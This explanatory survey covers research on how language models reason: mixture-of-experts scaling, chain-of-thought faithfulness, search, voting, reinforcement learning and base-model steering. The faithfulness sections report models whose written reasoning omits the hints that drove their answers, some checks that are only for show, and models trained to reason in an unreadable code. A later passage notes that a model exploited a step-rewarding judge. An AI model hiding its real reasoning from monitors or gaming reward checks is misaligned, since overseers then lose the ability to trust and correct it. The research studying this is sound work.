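The second task was to find the shortest route between two points in a network of 50, given a list of its links. The test networks were new, so the models could not rely on stored routes. Adding experts helped little, while making a dense model's vectors longer consistently improved its accuracy. Jelassi and colleagues proved a related limit for models with a single layer. In these models, attention has to fit all the relevant information about the network into one vector before the router picks an expert. If the vector is too short, adding experts cannot recover the missing information.

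The same split appeared in 20-layer models trained on about 65 billion tokens of ordinary text or mathematics. Scores on factual questions rose with total parameters, while scores on mathematics and commonsense tests depended more on active parameters. Beyond a certain size, the sparse models also had a larger gap between their scores on mathematics problems they had trained on and their scores on new ones, which suggests more memorising. But among models that predicted text equally well, sparse and dense ones did about equally well on the reasoning tests. The extra experts had improved reasoning, but less than the same number of parameters would have in a dense model.

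### When more experts make mathematics worse

Nakamura and colleagues trained 16-layer models on 125 billion tokens each, with 8 to 256 experts per layer, of which 2 to 16 were active for each token. As they added experts, the models kept getting better at predicting text and at TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, but accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, rose and then fell. It peaked at around 20 training tokens per parameter, or about 6 billion total parameters for this amount of text. At the same ratio, models that used more experts per token did better.

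Taking the most common of 128 answers to each problem raised scores, as did reinforcement learning on GSM8K, but with either method, models with too many parameters for their training data still did worse than smaller ones. Among models trained mostly on Python code, denser ones also did better on programming tests once enough parameters were active.

The likely cause is a shortage of training examples per expert. If tokens are spread evenly and a layer uses two of its eight experts for each token, each expert receives a quarter of the training tokens, or about 31 billion. With two of 256, each receives about 1 billion, which seems to be enough to store facts but not to learn a procedure well. Nakamura and colleagues expect that more training text could make sparser models the better choice for reasoning too, so the peak is not a fixed limit on what such models can do.

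### Storage and steps

DeepSeek's two V4 models show a similar split at a much larger scale. The scores below are for the base models.

| Test | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| FACTS Parametric (facts from memory) | 33.9 | 62.6 |
| SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) | 30.1 | 55.2 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 57.4 | 64.5 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 90.8 | 92.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 86.9 | 87.5 |

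DeepSeek trained both models to reason at length. It reports that Flash achieved comparable results on reasoning tasks when it could write more, but remained behind on knowledge. A model can make up for less computation per token by writing out more reasoning, but this doesn't give it facts it never stored.

The comparison is only suggestive, because V4-Pro also has more layers than Flash (61 versus 43) and nearly four times as many active parameters, and two of the reasoning tests leave little room for improvement. Flash also beats DeepSeek's older V3.2 on both factual tests, with less than half its total parameters. Total size limits how much a model can store, but how well it uses that capacity depends on its training.

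For a given quality of training, total parameters mainly set how much a model can store, while depth and the number of tokens it writes set how many steps it can chain. The evidence about storage is fairly direct. The evidence about steps comes mostly from the theory of bounded depth and from experiments with other models, such as the small transformers that could track more rearrangements when they had more layers. Jelassi and colleagues kept the number of layers fixed, and so did Nakamura and colleagues in their main experiments, so their results show that computation per token matters for reasoning but don't show that longer chains do. The line between memorisation and reasoning tasks is also uncertain. Jelassi and colleagues count HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation, as commonsense reasoning, while Nakamura and colleagues count it as memorisation.

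The results count against the view that models solve mathematics problems by looking up stored answers, since more storage should then have helped. They are more consistent with pattern matching by swapping interchangeable parts. In Chang and colleagues' tests, extra parameters didn't slow the growth in the amount of training data such a learner needs. It must see each step in many contexts, and dividing the same text among more experts gives each expert fewer examples.

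## Whether the written steps cause the answer

Writing more tokens lets a model chain more dependent steps, but the model may not use everything it writes. Suppose a reasoning model writes "17 × 24 = 408, 408 − 39 = 369" and answers 369. This working may show how the model reached the answer, or it may be a plausible account written while the model used another method. The model might have reached 369 without writing any working. If it needed the working, it may have needed the number 408, or only some extra tokens before the answer, whatever they said.

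Researchers often discuss all of these possibilities under the name "faithfulness", but one can be true without another, so each needs its own test. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it carried the 1 was false, and it came too late to affect the sum. A model that tracked cups by writing "teapot" and "Tuesday" would depend completely on its text, although a reader would learn nothing from it.

### Hints that go unmentioned

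Researchers usually test whether a chain of thought accurately describes how the model reached its answer by adding a hint to the question. They give the model a multiple-choice question twice, once unchanged and once with a line such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (A)". If the answer changes to A, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions it. If a hint changes 40 answers and the chain of thought mentions it in 10 of those cases, the mention rate is 25%.

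Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, used a subtler hint by rearranging the options in the example questions so that the right answer was always A. The models' answers shifted towards A, but their written steps gave other reasons. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on reasoning models with several kinds of hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

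These omissions matter to developers who hope to catch misbehaviour by reading chains of thought. They are weaker evidence of whether the written steps contribute to the answer, because a model may still need written steps to reach an answer even when a hint determines which answer it reaches.

The method also works only if models use the hints. Anthropic has said in system cards that such tests no longer work because newer models don't. A LessWrong post whose title begins *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work on* disputes this, though its writers rate its rigour as similar to or slightly below that of an interim research update.

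Training gives little reason to expect a model's written steps to describe accurately how it reached its answer. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts reinforcement learning encourages accurate descriptions. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a false description gets the same reward as a true one that ends in the same answer.

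### Cutting and corrupting the working

Researchers can test whether an answer depends on the written steps by changing them and having the model answer again. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut the steps short, added mistakes to them, reworded them or replaced them with dots. If a model gives the same answer without half of the steps, the answer probably didn't depend much on that half.

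The effect of changing the written steps varied greatly between tasks. It was largest on algebra problems and logic puzzles, and smallest on science questions that mainly test knowledge. Extra tokens alone didn't explain the benefit of writing out the steps. The exact wording didn't explain it either, so Lanham and colleagues found little sign that the models were hiding useful information in their phrasing. On most tasks, larger and more capable models depended less on what they wrote. All of the models tested predate reasoning models.

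If inserting a mistake into the written steps changes a model's answer, the answer depends on the text, but the model may have copied the mistake rather than calculated anything from it. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that inserting a wrong value at the end of a chain of thought generally affected answers more than cutting off the end, and that models often copied the wrong value.

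### Scoring single steps

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, tested steps one at a time. They slightly changed the numbers in a step, in the working before it, or in both. Each time, they cut the text immediately after the step, added "The final result is", and measured the probability of the model's original answer. They combined the four probabilities into a score:

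score = ½ (|P₁₁ − P₁₀| + |P₀₁ − P₀₀|)

The first subscript is 1 if the earlier working is intact and 0 if it is altered, and the second subscript marks the step in the same way. The first difference therefore measures whether the model needs the step when the earlier working is right. The second difference measures whether a correct step can lead the model to the answer when the earlier working is wrong.

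The following probabilities for the egg problem are invented. If the four probabilities for "340 + 68 = 408" are 0.90, 0.20, 0.60 and 0.10, in the order of the formula, the score is ½(0.70 + 0.50) = 0.60. If those for a later check, "369 + 39 = 408", are 0.990, 0.988, 0.104 and 0.100, the score is ½(0.002 + 0.004) = 0.003. Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if it scores 0.005 or less.

On MATH's competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps from Qwen3.6-35B were decorative by this measure, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Nemotron kept most of its accuracy when the researchers removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps from its finished solutions, but removing the highest-scoring steps quickly ruined its accuracy.

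However, the score can miss a step that affects the answer only through later steps. If a model is forced to answer just after "17 × 20 = 340", it may be unlikely to produce 369 whether the line contains 340 or 342. The line then scores close to zero, although the model will use the 340 to write 408. This may be part of why most low-scoring steps are intermediate calculations and why later steps tend to score higher. Removing steps from a finished solution can't rule out this indirect effect, because the 408 remains when the 340 is removed. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss some causal paths. The 30% to 60% figures are best read as the share of steps with little direct effect on the answer, which could be larger than the share a model could skip.

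A training experiment gives better evidence that models write more than they need. After training on 300 shortened solutions, Nemotron3-Nano-30B kept its accuracy of 88% on MATH while the average length of its working fell from 732 tokens to 488. (This is a reduction of one third, not 66% as the paper states.) The model had to write every line of these shorter solutions itself, so it couldn't rely on results left over from a longer version. Training may also have taught it to do some of the missing steps internally.

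Even a correct check can have no effect on the answer. In some cases the researchers altered the working before a correct check but left the check unchanged, and the model still gave the wrong answer. They then calculated the average difference between activations for high-scoring and low-scoring steps and added it to the activations for the check. At best, this corrected the answer in about 51% of these cases. Whether a model uses a written step evidently depends partly on its internal state, even when the words are the same.

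### Where the answer stops changing

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the point in a solution where the model settles on its answer. They cut the reasoning after each sentence, had the model answer immediately, and recorded its confidence. They kept only solutions where the reasoning had clearly helped, meaning that the model was wrong without it and that it raised the model's confidence in the correct answer by at least 0.5.

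For gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, confidence on MATH problems usually stayed near its starting level and then jumped. The largest rise from a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Scalena and colleagues call the sentence with the largest rise the "commitment boundary". Its position depended mainly on the model. Gemma-4-26B often reached it after 13% to 23% of its reasoning tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. The reasoning after the boundary still included rechecks and expressions of doubt, but the answers hardly changed.

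The researchers tested both sides of the boundary by changing numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to problems from AIME 2025, a difficult school competition. The table shows how often the model's answer stayed the same.

| Numbers changed | Before the boundary | After the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the contrast, because the model still had the complete, correct earlier part in its input when the researchers changed the later text, but had nothing else to work from when they changed the earlier part. Changing half the later numbers also altered 28% of the answers, so the later text can affect the outcome if it contains enough errors.

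Before the boundary, the models often settled on a different answer with high confidence and then abandoned it. Solutions with such a change were generally more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer. When gpt-oss-20b attempted the same problem several times, it tended to pass through the same provisional answers, which suggests that the text before the boundary reflects something about how the model solved the problem.

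The long series of checks at the end is harder to interpret. Even a check that could catch a mistake leaves the answer unchanged when there is no mistake to find. If a check overturns an answer, the boundary will usually come after that check, so the text beyond it will contain few successful checks. Scalena and colleagues show that models could often stop earlier on these problems without changing their answers. The correct checks that had no effect in Zhao and colleagues' experiment are better evidence that some checking is only for show.

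### Training on the wrong maze

A model can depend on extra tokens without depending on their meaning. Kambhampati's group tested this in *Beyond Semantics* by training small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The correct working came from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of squares it can reach and next explores the one with the lowest value of

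f = g + h

where g is the number of moves from the start to that square, and h is the number of further moves to the goal if there were no walls. For a square five moves from the start, three columns and four rows from the goal, f is 5 + 7 = 12. Each line of working records the algorithm adding a square to its list or finishing with one, so a program can check every line.

Three models each trained on 500,000 maze examples. The first received only the mazes and their solutions, the second also received the correct A* working, and the third received working from different mazes. The table shows the percentage of new mazes each model solved.

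| Training examples | Mazes like those in training | Mazes with open caves |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 10.0 | 0.1 |
| Correct working | 79.9 | 0.0 |
| Working from other mazes | 83.3 | 11.7 |

The third model never wrote valid working for the maze it was solving, yet it slightly outperformed the model trained on correct working. Reinforcement learning on the final answers widened the gap on the familiar kind of maze, to 99.5% accuracy against 89.6%. In another pair of models, trained on cave-like mazes, reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of the one trained on correct working from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct answers that came with valid working fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

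The meaning of the A* steps can't explain the third model's success. The theory of blank tokens suggests that the extra tokens may help by giving the model more positions where it can process the maze in parallel. The model can also use the moves it has already written in the solution to choose the next one. The experiment doesn't establish that either of these explains the result.

It also doesn't show that the second model ignored its correct working. When the group mixed correct and swapped working in the training data, accuracy fell and then rose as the swapped share increased. They conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. But the same pattern could arise if models learn to use working that is always correct and to ignore working that is always irrelevant, because neither strategy is reliable when the two are mixed. Changing the second model's working while it solved a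 maze would help to separate these explanations.

### Content and length

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, found that not just any long text is enough when models solve ordinary mathematics problems, although the maze results might suggest otherwise. Comparing the accuracy of long and short solutions would be misleading, because models write more on problems that are difficult for them. For Qwen3-4B, the raw correlation between length and accuracy was −0.252.

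Researchers had 25 models answer the same questions repeatedly, then paired short solutions with ones that followed the same plan but were at least 1.5 times as long. In the main group of 13 reasoning models, the longer solutions were 0.5 percentage points less accurate on MATH problems, which is almost no difference. Reasoning models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output gained 1.9 points from the extra length. Some conventional models gained on the easier word problems in GSM8K, and Mistral-7B gained 7.9 points. Where longer solutions did better, the extra text more often checked or tested a result. Restating or elaborating on a step made no difference.

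In a second experiment, the researchers wrote short and long versions of a solution with the same calculations and then hid the numbers so that the model couldn't copy them. The long versions usually did slightly better. Hiding every number roughly tripled this advantage, while irrelevant filler of the same length gave no advantage.

A solution with its numbers hidden can still show the model that it should multiply the trays by the eggs in each tray and subtract the cracked ones. So the useful content in this experiment was closer to a plan than to a store of intermediate results. Wang and Reid say that neither meaning nor extra computation fully explains their findings. The size of the effect also depended on which model rewrote the solution and how the researchers judged whether two versions were equivalent.

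### Why the results differ

A model's answer depends more on its written steps when the problem requires them. Many MATH problems are easy for recent models, so a model may have the answer long before it stops writing. But in He and colleagues' rearrangement task, replacing the chain with filler reduced accuracy to chance. A high share of steps can therefore have no effect on the answers to easy problems, even if the model depends entirely on its steps for hard ones.

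The effect of errors in the written steps also depends on when researchers introduce them. A small model trained from scratch learns whatever relation its data contain between the steps and the answer, or no relation if the data contain none. If the errors appear only after training, the model has had no chance to adapt to them. If they appear in a prompt's worked examples, the model can still write valid steps of its own. Kambhampati's group also fine-tuned Qwen3 8B, which had already been trained on ordinary text, and found results broadly similar to those from the small models. They caution that its earlier training, whose data and methods they don't know, could have affected these results.

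Text that researchers write or alter also differs from what a model would write. In a pilot, Wang and Reid tested whether the target model would have produced such text, and the test rejected the first token of all 335 long rewrites. A model may therefore answer wrongly after reading such text because the wording is unfamiliar rather than because a step is missing.

The effect of model size is unclear. Larger models depended less on their written steps in Lanham and colleagues' 2023 tests, but they generally had fewer decorative steps in the newer tests by Zhao and colleagues. The newer models came from several developers and had been trained specifically on reasoning, so their size wasn't the only difference.

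### Necessary steps and readable steps

In their position paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Kambhampati and colleagues urge researchers to stop calling these tokens "reasoning" or "thinking". They accept that the tokens improve accuracy, but they object that people treat the text as an account they can use to judge the answer. They cite a study in which people saw answers they couldn't check themselves. Participants trusted the answers more when they also saw the model's reasoning or a summary of it, whether or not the answers were correct.

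The position paper also argues that making the text readable can lower accuracy. DeepSeek's R1-Zero model mixed English and Chinese in its working. According to the paper, retraining the model on carefully prepared English text made it less accurate, with no measured improvement in the validity of its steps. The paper recommends checking the solution instead, and letting developers optimise the intermediate tokens for accuracy even if the tokens no longer look like language.

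For example, they dispute DeepSeek's suggestion that the "aha" R1 sometimes writes before changing course is a sign of sudden insight. They argue that the next forward pass differs only in having one more token in its input. Scalena and colleagues did find sudden changes in confidence, but the model often expressed doubt after it had settled on its answer, so such phrases are a poor guide to when its answer changes.

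None of this shows that the steps are unnecessary. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, measure necessity separately from readability. If p is the probability of the answer after the original chain and q is its probability without one, their measure is

necessity = (ln p − ln q) / −(ln p + ln q)

With p = 0.9 and q = 0.1 it is about 0.91, and when the two probabilities are equal it is 0. They also test whether the exact words matter by rewording the chain, and whether its content matters by replacing it with reasoning from another task.

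The researchers tested these measures on models trained to have known faults. One model learned to write its steps in a fixed code, so it could depend on text that a reader wouldn't understand. Another learned to write sensible working when the prompt had given it the answer, so its working was readable but unnecessary. A step can therefore help produce the answer without faithfully reporting how the model reached it, and Kambhampati's evidence against the steps having a readable meaning doesn't rule this out.

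*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) takes a position between these two. It compares three explanations of multi-step reasoning: the meaning of the written text, the sequence of internal states, and extra computation of any kind. Wang favours internal states as the default explanation and treats the text as only a partial view of them. He agrees with Kambhampati that the text isn't the reasoning itself, but holds that real reasoning happens inside the model. The main evidence is that activations can reveal whether an answer will be correct before the text does, and that changing them can improve reasoning without a written chain.

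Wang accepts that written steps matter more when a task forces the model to use them, such as when another program must execute each one. Wang also warns that many experiments, including simple comparisons of prompts with and without steps, can't distinguish between the three explanations.

Internal states and text are harder to tell apart when an ordinary transformer works on a long problem like the cups, because the sequence of internal states then has to pass through the text. Wang's default fits best when a model can find the answer before it finishes writing.

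Wang would reconsider if experiments with equal amounts of computation repeatedly showed that changing a written step had more influence than changing the internal states. Nadgir and colleagues' equation-solving models often continued from an equation inserted from another problem and solved that one instead. This provides part of such a test, but it lacks a matched change to the same models' activations.

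## Sampling, search and training on long reasoning

As Dziri and colleagues argued, small error rates matter in a long chain of steps. At 99% accuracy per step, all 100 steps of a chain are correct only 37% of the time. If the model catches and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, the effective error rate falls to 0.1% per step, and the same chain succeeds about 90% of the time.

Repair only delays the problem, because the model's chance of getting through 1,000 steps is again 37%. To raise that to 90%, it could leave only one error uncorrected in 10,000 steps. Repair can also do harm. If the model wrongly "corrects" one good step in 200, its chance of getting through 100 steps falls from 90% to about 55%.

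### Voting and checking

A model can also work through the same problem several times, in varied ways, and return the most common final answer. This method, described in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang and colleagues, 2022), needs no further training. It beat a single chain of thought on all four language models in the study.

Voting works when a model's wrong answers differ from each other. A model that solves the egg problem correctly 40% of the time will usually win the vote with 369 if its wrong answers are scattered over many numbers. If its mistakes all lead to the same number, voting can lower accuracy. Suppose every wrong attempt gives 379. A vote among 25 attempts is then right 85% of the time if the model answers 369 in 60% of its attempts, but only 15% of the time if it answers 369 in 40% of them.

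*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports how much voting helped several models on the 30 problems in AIME 2024. The last two models in the table are small ones that DeepSeek trained on solutions written by its reasoning model R1.

| Model | One attempt (%) | Vote among 64 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 13.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.0 | 26.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28.9 | 52.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.5 | 83.3 |

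Voting doesn't help on problems where the model rarely samples the right answer, which probably explains GPT-4o's small gain. A gain from voting also isn't evidence for either side of the dispute about reasoning, because voting would help both a system that retrieved approximate solutions and one that calculated properly but made occasional slips.

A checker can do better than a vote, because it can pick out a right answer that appears only once. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n solutions and a checker chooses one. The checker might be a set of tests for a computer program, or a second model trained to judge solutions. With a perfect checker, the method succeeds whenever at least one attempt is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of that in k attempts is

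pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem only 5% of the time has a 92% chance of at least one success in 50 attempts.

An imperfect checker removes much of this benefit. Suppose the checker accepts every right answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. For the same model, 5% of all attempts are right and accepted, and 4.75% are wrong but accepted, so an accepted answer is right only 51% of the time, however many attempts the model makes.

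### Search with outside software

Voting and best-of-n treat each solution as a whole, so they waste a good beginning that has a bad end. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao and colleagues, 2023) instead has the model explore solutions step by step. One of its tests is the Game of 24, in which a player must combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24, using each number once. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution goes as follows:

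- 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10
- 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6
- 4 × 6 = 24.

*Algorithm of Thoughts* (2023) estimates that any four numbers allow nearly 13,000 different expressions. A bad first step can make it impossible to reach 24. If a player starts with 4 + 9 = 13, the remaining numbers are 10, 13 and 13, and no combination of those makes 24. A model that writes a single short solution can't go back and try a different first step. According to *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling* (2023), GPT-4 solved only 4% of these puzzles with chain-of-thought prompting.

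Yao and colleagues wrote a program that prompts the model for several possible next steps, then prompts it to rate each result as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible" to turn into 24. The program keeps the promising positions and repeats the process from them. This significantly improved on both chain of thought and voting but used far more computation. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the number of positions at about 70 per puzzle, with one call to the model to propose each and three to rate it. That is about 280 calls, so comparing the result with a single chain of thought unfairly favors the search.

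The remaining numbers are a complete state, like the order of the five cups, so the method's success supports the view that written states let a model work through a problem. But the program stores the alternatives and selects which to pursue, so the programmers deserve much of the credit for the search.

### Search inside the chain of thought

A model can also search within its own text, without an outside program to control when it turns back. It might write that 4 + 9 = 13 leaves 10, 13 and 13, try a few combinations, note that none works, and start again with 13 − 9. The failed attempt stays in the text, so the model has to write something that keeps later passes from using it.

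This text can help a model as well as distract it. Two separate samples may both fail by starting with 4 + 9, but a model that has already written down that failure can avoid repeating it. *DeepSeek-R1* gives this as the main reason voting doesn't close the gap between ordinary models and reasoning models. On 366 competition problems from 2024, R1 solved 61.8% and wrote an average of 8,793 tokens per problem, while GPT-4o solved 24.7% and wrote 711. Voting among 16 GPT-4o answers used about 11,400 tokens per problem but hardly improved GPT-4o's score.

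The result favours the view that long reasoning is computation, since we would expect it if later steps build on earlier ones. But R1 and GPT-4o also differ in their training, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of long reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 is a closer comparison because DeepSeek built it from the same base model as R1. It solved 39.2% of the AIME 2024 problems in one attempt, and R1 solved 79.8%.

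Even R1 sometimes gets stuck on a wrong approach, and then a fresh start helps. Voting raised its AIME score to 86.7% (26 of the 30 problems). At least one of 64 attempts was right on 90% (27 problems), so a better way of choosing among the attempts could have gained at most one more problem.

### Training on checkable answers

OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 but published few details of its training. DeepSeek described its own method at length four months later. The company first made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base, without showing it any examples of good reasoning. DeepSeek prompted the model to write its reasoning between two markers and then give an answer. The reward had two parts, one for a correct answer and one for using the right format.

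For each question the model wrote 16 responses, and the algorithm compared them with each other:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

Here rᵢ is the reward for response i, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over all 16 rewards. Training makes the tokens of a response more probable if A is positive and less probable if it is negative. Ignoring the reward for format, suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right. The mean is then 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so A is +1.73 for each right response and −0.58 for each wrong one.

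Every token in a response gets the same A, whether it belongs to a crucial step or a pointless one. If responses that include a check are right more often, training makes checks more common, including some that contribute nothing. This may partly explain why reasoning models write so many steps that have no effect on the answer.

The formula also explains much of the later dispute. If all 16 answers are wrong, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 56% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, but the chance falls to 1.6% if it solves the problem once in 1,000 attempts. This kind of training can therefore reinforce only solutions that the model already finds occasionally, although progress on easier problems may help it start solving harder ones.

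R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps, and voting raised it to 86.7%. Its responses grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. At one point it suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more. The reward did not specify these habits. To make R1, DeepSeek added thousands of examples of readable reasoning, more reinforcement learning and training on general tasks.

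The base model's training data already contained examples of such habits, though. It included a great deal of mathematics and code, with many examples of written reasoning, as *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges. Some of the web pages also contained answers from OpenAI's models. To test whether such text was necessary, DeepSeek applied the same kind of training to Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released before o1. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the instruction-tuned version. Reinforcement learning evidently doesn't need text from earlier reasoning models, but ordinary training data also contain many examples of people checking their work.

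DeepSeek also tried two more elaborate methods of training R1 and gave them up. In one, a second model rewarded individual steps. The researchers found it hard to define a step and to judge whether it was right, and the model learned to exploit flaws in the second model's judgement. In the other, a program searched through partial solutions with Monte Carlo tree search, the technique behind the Go program AlphaGo. A text can continue in vastly more ways than a board game, so DeepSeek limited the search, which left the model stuck with mediocre solutions. The researchers also had difficulty training a network to estimate how promising a partial solution was. DeepSeek cautions that others might still make these methods work, and both can help to choose or guide answers after training.

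### What base models can already do

Reinforcement learning might teach a model to solve new kinds of problem, or only make it more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these possibilities by comparing base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. They gave each model many attempts and counted a problem as solved if any of k attempts was right.

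The trained models were ahead when each model had one attempt at a problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and then overtook them on every mathematics test. On the Minerva test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. The trained models' output had become less varied, and the share of problems they solved within 256 attempts shrank as training went on.

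An example with two problems shows how the curves can cross. Suppose the base model solves one problem 30% of the time and the other 2% of the time, while the trained model solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. With one attempt, the base model averages 16% and the trained model 45%. With 128 attempts, the base model averages 96% and the trained model 50%.

Yue and colleagues also found that the base models assigned high probability to the solutions that the trained models wrote. They concluded that training had made the models better at finding good solutions but hadn't given them new ones. This fits the view that the models' reasoning skill comes from patterns in the original training data.

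However, a right answer after hundreds of attempts can be luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 64% chance of finding the right one in 1,024 tries. The researchers therefore read the working for the hardest problems that each model solved. The base model produced at least one correct solution with sound reasoning for 24 of 25 such GSM8K questions, and the trained model did so for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the counts were 5 of 6 for the base model, leaving out one unclear case, and 4 of 6 for the trained model. Luck doesn't explain the base models' successes on school problems, but the AIME sample is too small to settle much. The researchers found the same pattern in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

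The length of training is a more serious limitation. One of the programming models trained for 832 steps and R1-Zero for 10,400. The steps in the two projects aren't directly comparable, but a model may need a long run before it can build new solutions out of ones that training has already reinforced. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disagrees with Yue and colleagues, arguing that training with a curriculum, a planned sequence of problems, can take a model beyond its base model's abilities. This is plausible because a model that starts with easier problems will get some right and earn rewards it can learn from. Yue and colleagues limit their claim to current methods and suggest longer training and better exploration as remedies. But coverage was shrinking during the training they followed, so simply continuing it might not have helped.

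*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that newer base models from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 families can solve difficult tasks without worked examples, even when few samples succeed. It recommends measuring such models by pass@k with many samples, especially after what it calls the "reasoning stage" of their training. A base model that has been through such a stage is no longer a good stand-in for one trained only on ordinary text.

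### Steering a base model

If training mainly changes which skills a model uses and when, then a base model should do much better when something else makes those choices for it. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) built a hybrid to test this in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They sorted a reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each category, they then found a vector that pushes the base model towards writing that kind of sentence when added to the base model's activations.

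In the hybrid, the base model writes the text while the reasoning model runs alongside it. Where the two agree on the next token, nothing changes. Where they disagree, the reasoning model's activations determine the category, and the matching vector steers the base model. The researchers measured how much of the difference in accuracy this recovers:

recovery = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

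Some of their results on MATH-500 are below. All three models in the table started from the base model Qwen2.5-32B.

| Reasoning model | Training | Base (%) | Hybrid (%) | Reasoning model (%) | Recovery (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60 |
| R1-Distill-32B | Copying R1's solutions | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15 |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14 |

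Across three mathematics tests, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the difference for four models trained purely by reinforcement learning, and about 11% for four that had learned from R1's solutions. For the first group, steering affected only about 5% to 12% of tokens. Random vectors made the base model worse, and choosing categories at random cut recovery to 20% to 28%, so the vectors' effects were specific to each kind of step.

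Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use skills its base already has, while copying another model's solutions can teach it new ones. The evidence is weaker on harder problems than the 76% average suggests. For the two larger models, recovery on the competition problems was between 49% and 60%, so up to about half of the improvement remains unexplained. The hybrid also relies on a trained reasoning model to decide where to intervene, and the researchers fitted the vectors to the tokens that model chose. They acknowledge that the low figures for copied solutions might reflect a weakness in their fitting method.

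DeepSeek's results agree with the distinction between reinforcement learning and training on a stronger model's solutions. Qwen2.5-32B reached 47.0% on AIME 2024 after DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, and 72.6% when DeepSeek instead trained the same base model on R1's solutions. Yue and colleagues likewise found that copying a stronger model can extend the range of problems a model solves.

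### Sampling without training

In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) changed how they sampled text from a base model without changing its parameters. They sampled solutions in proportion to p⁴, where p is the probability the model gives to a whole solution. This strongly favors the more probable solutions.

Lowering the temperature sharpens the distribution one token at a time rather than over whole solutions. Suppose one opening leads to a single solution with probability 0.4, and another leads to three solutions with probability 0.2 each. With squares instead of fourth powers, lowering the temperature gives the openings weights of 0.4² = 0.16 and 0.6² = 0.36, which favours the second. Squaring the probabilities of whole solutions gives weights of 0.16 and 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, which favours the first. Sharpening over whole solutions can therefore pass over an opening that is likely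 overall but leads only to solutions that are each less likely.

The software can't calculate p⁴ for every possible text, so it repeatedly revises a draft as the solution grows. Each time, it picks a random point and has the model rewrite everything after it. It then keeps or rejects the new version without checking whether the answer is right, with a probability that depends on how likely each version is under the model.

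The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in percentages. HumanEval tests programming and GPQA tests science.

| Method | MATH-500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Sampling from p⁴ | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

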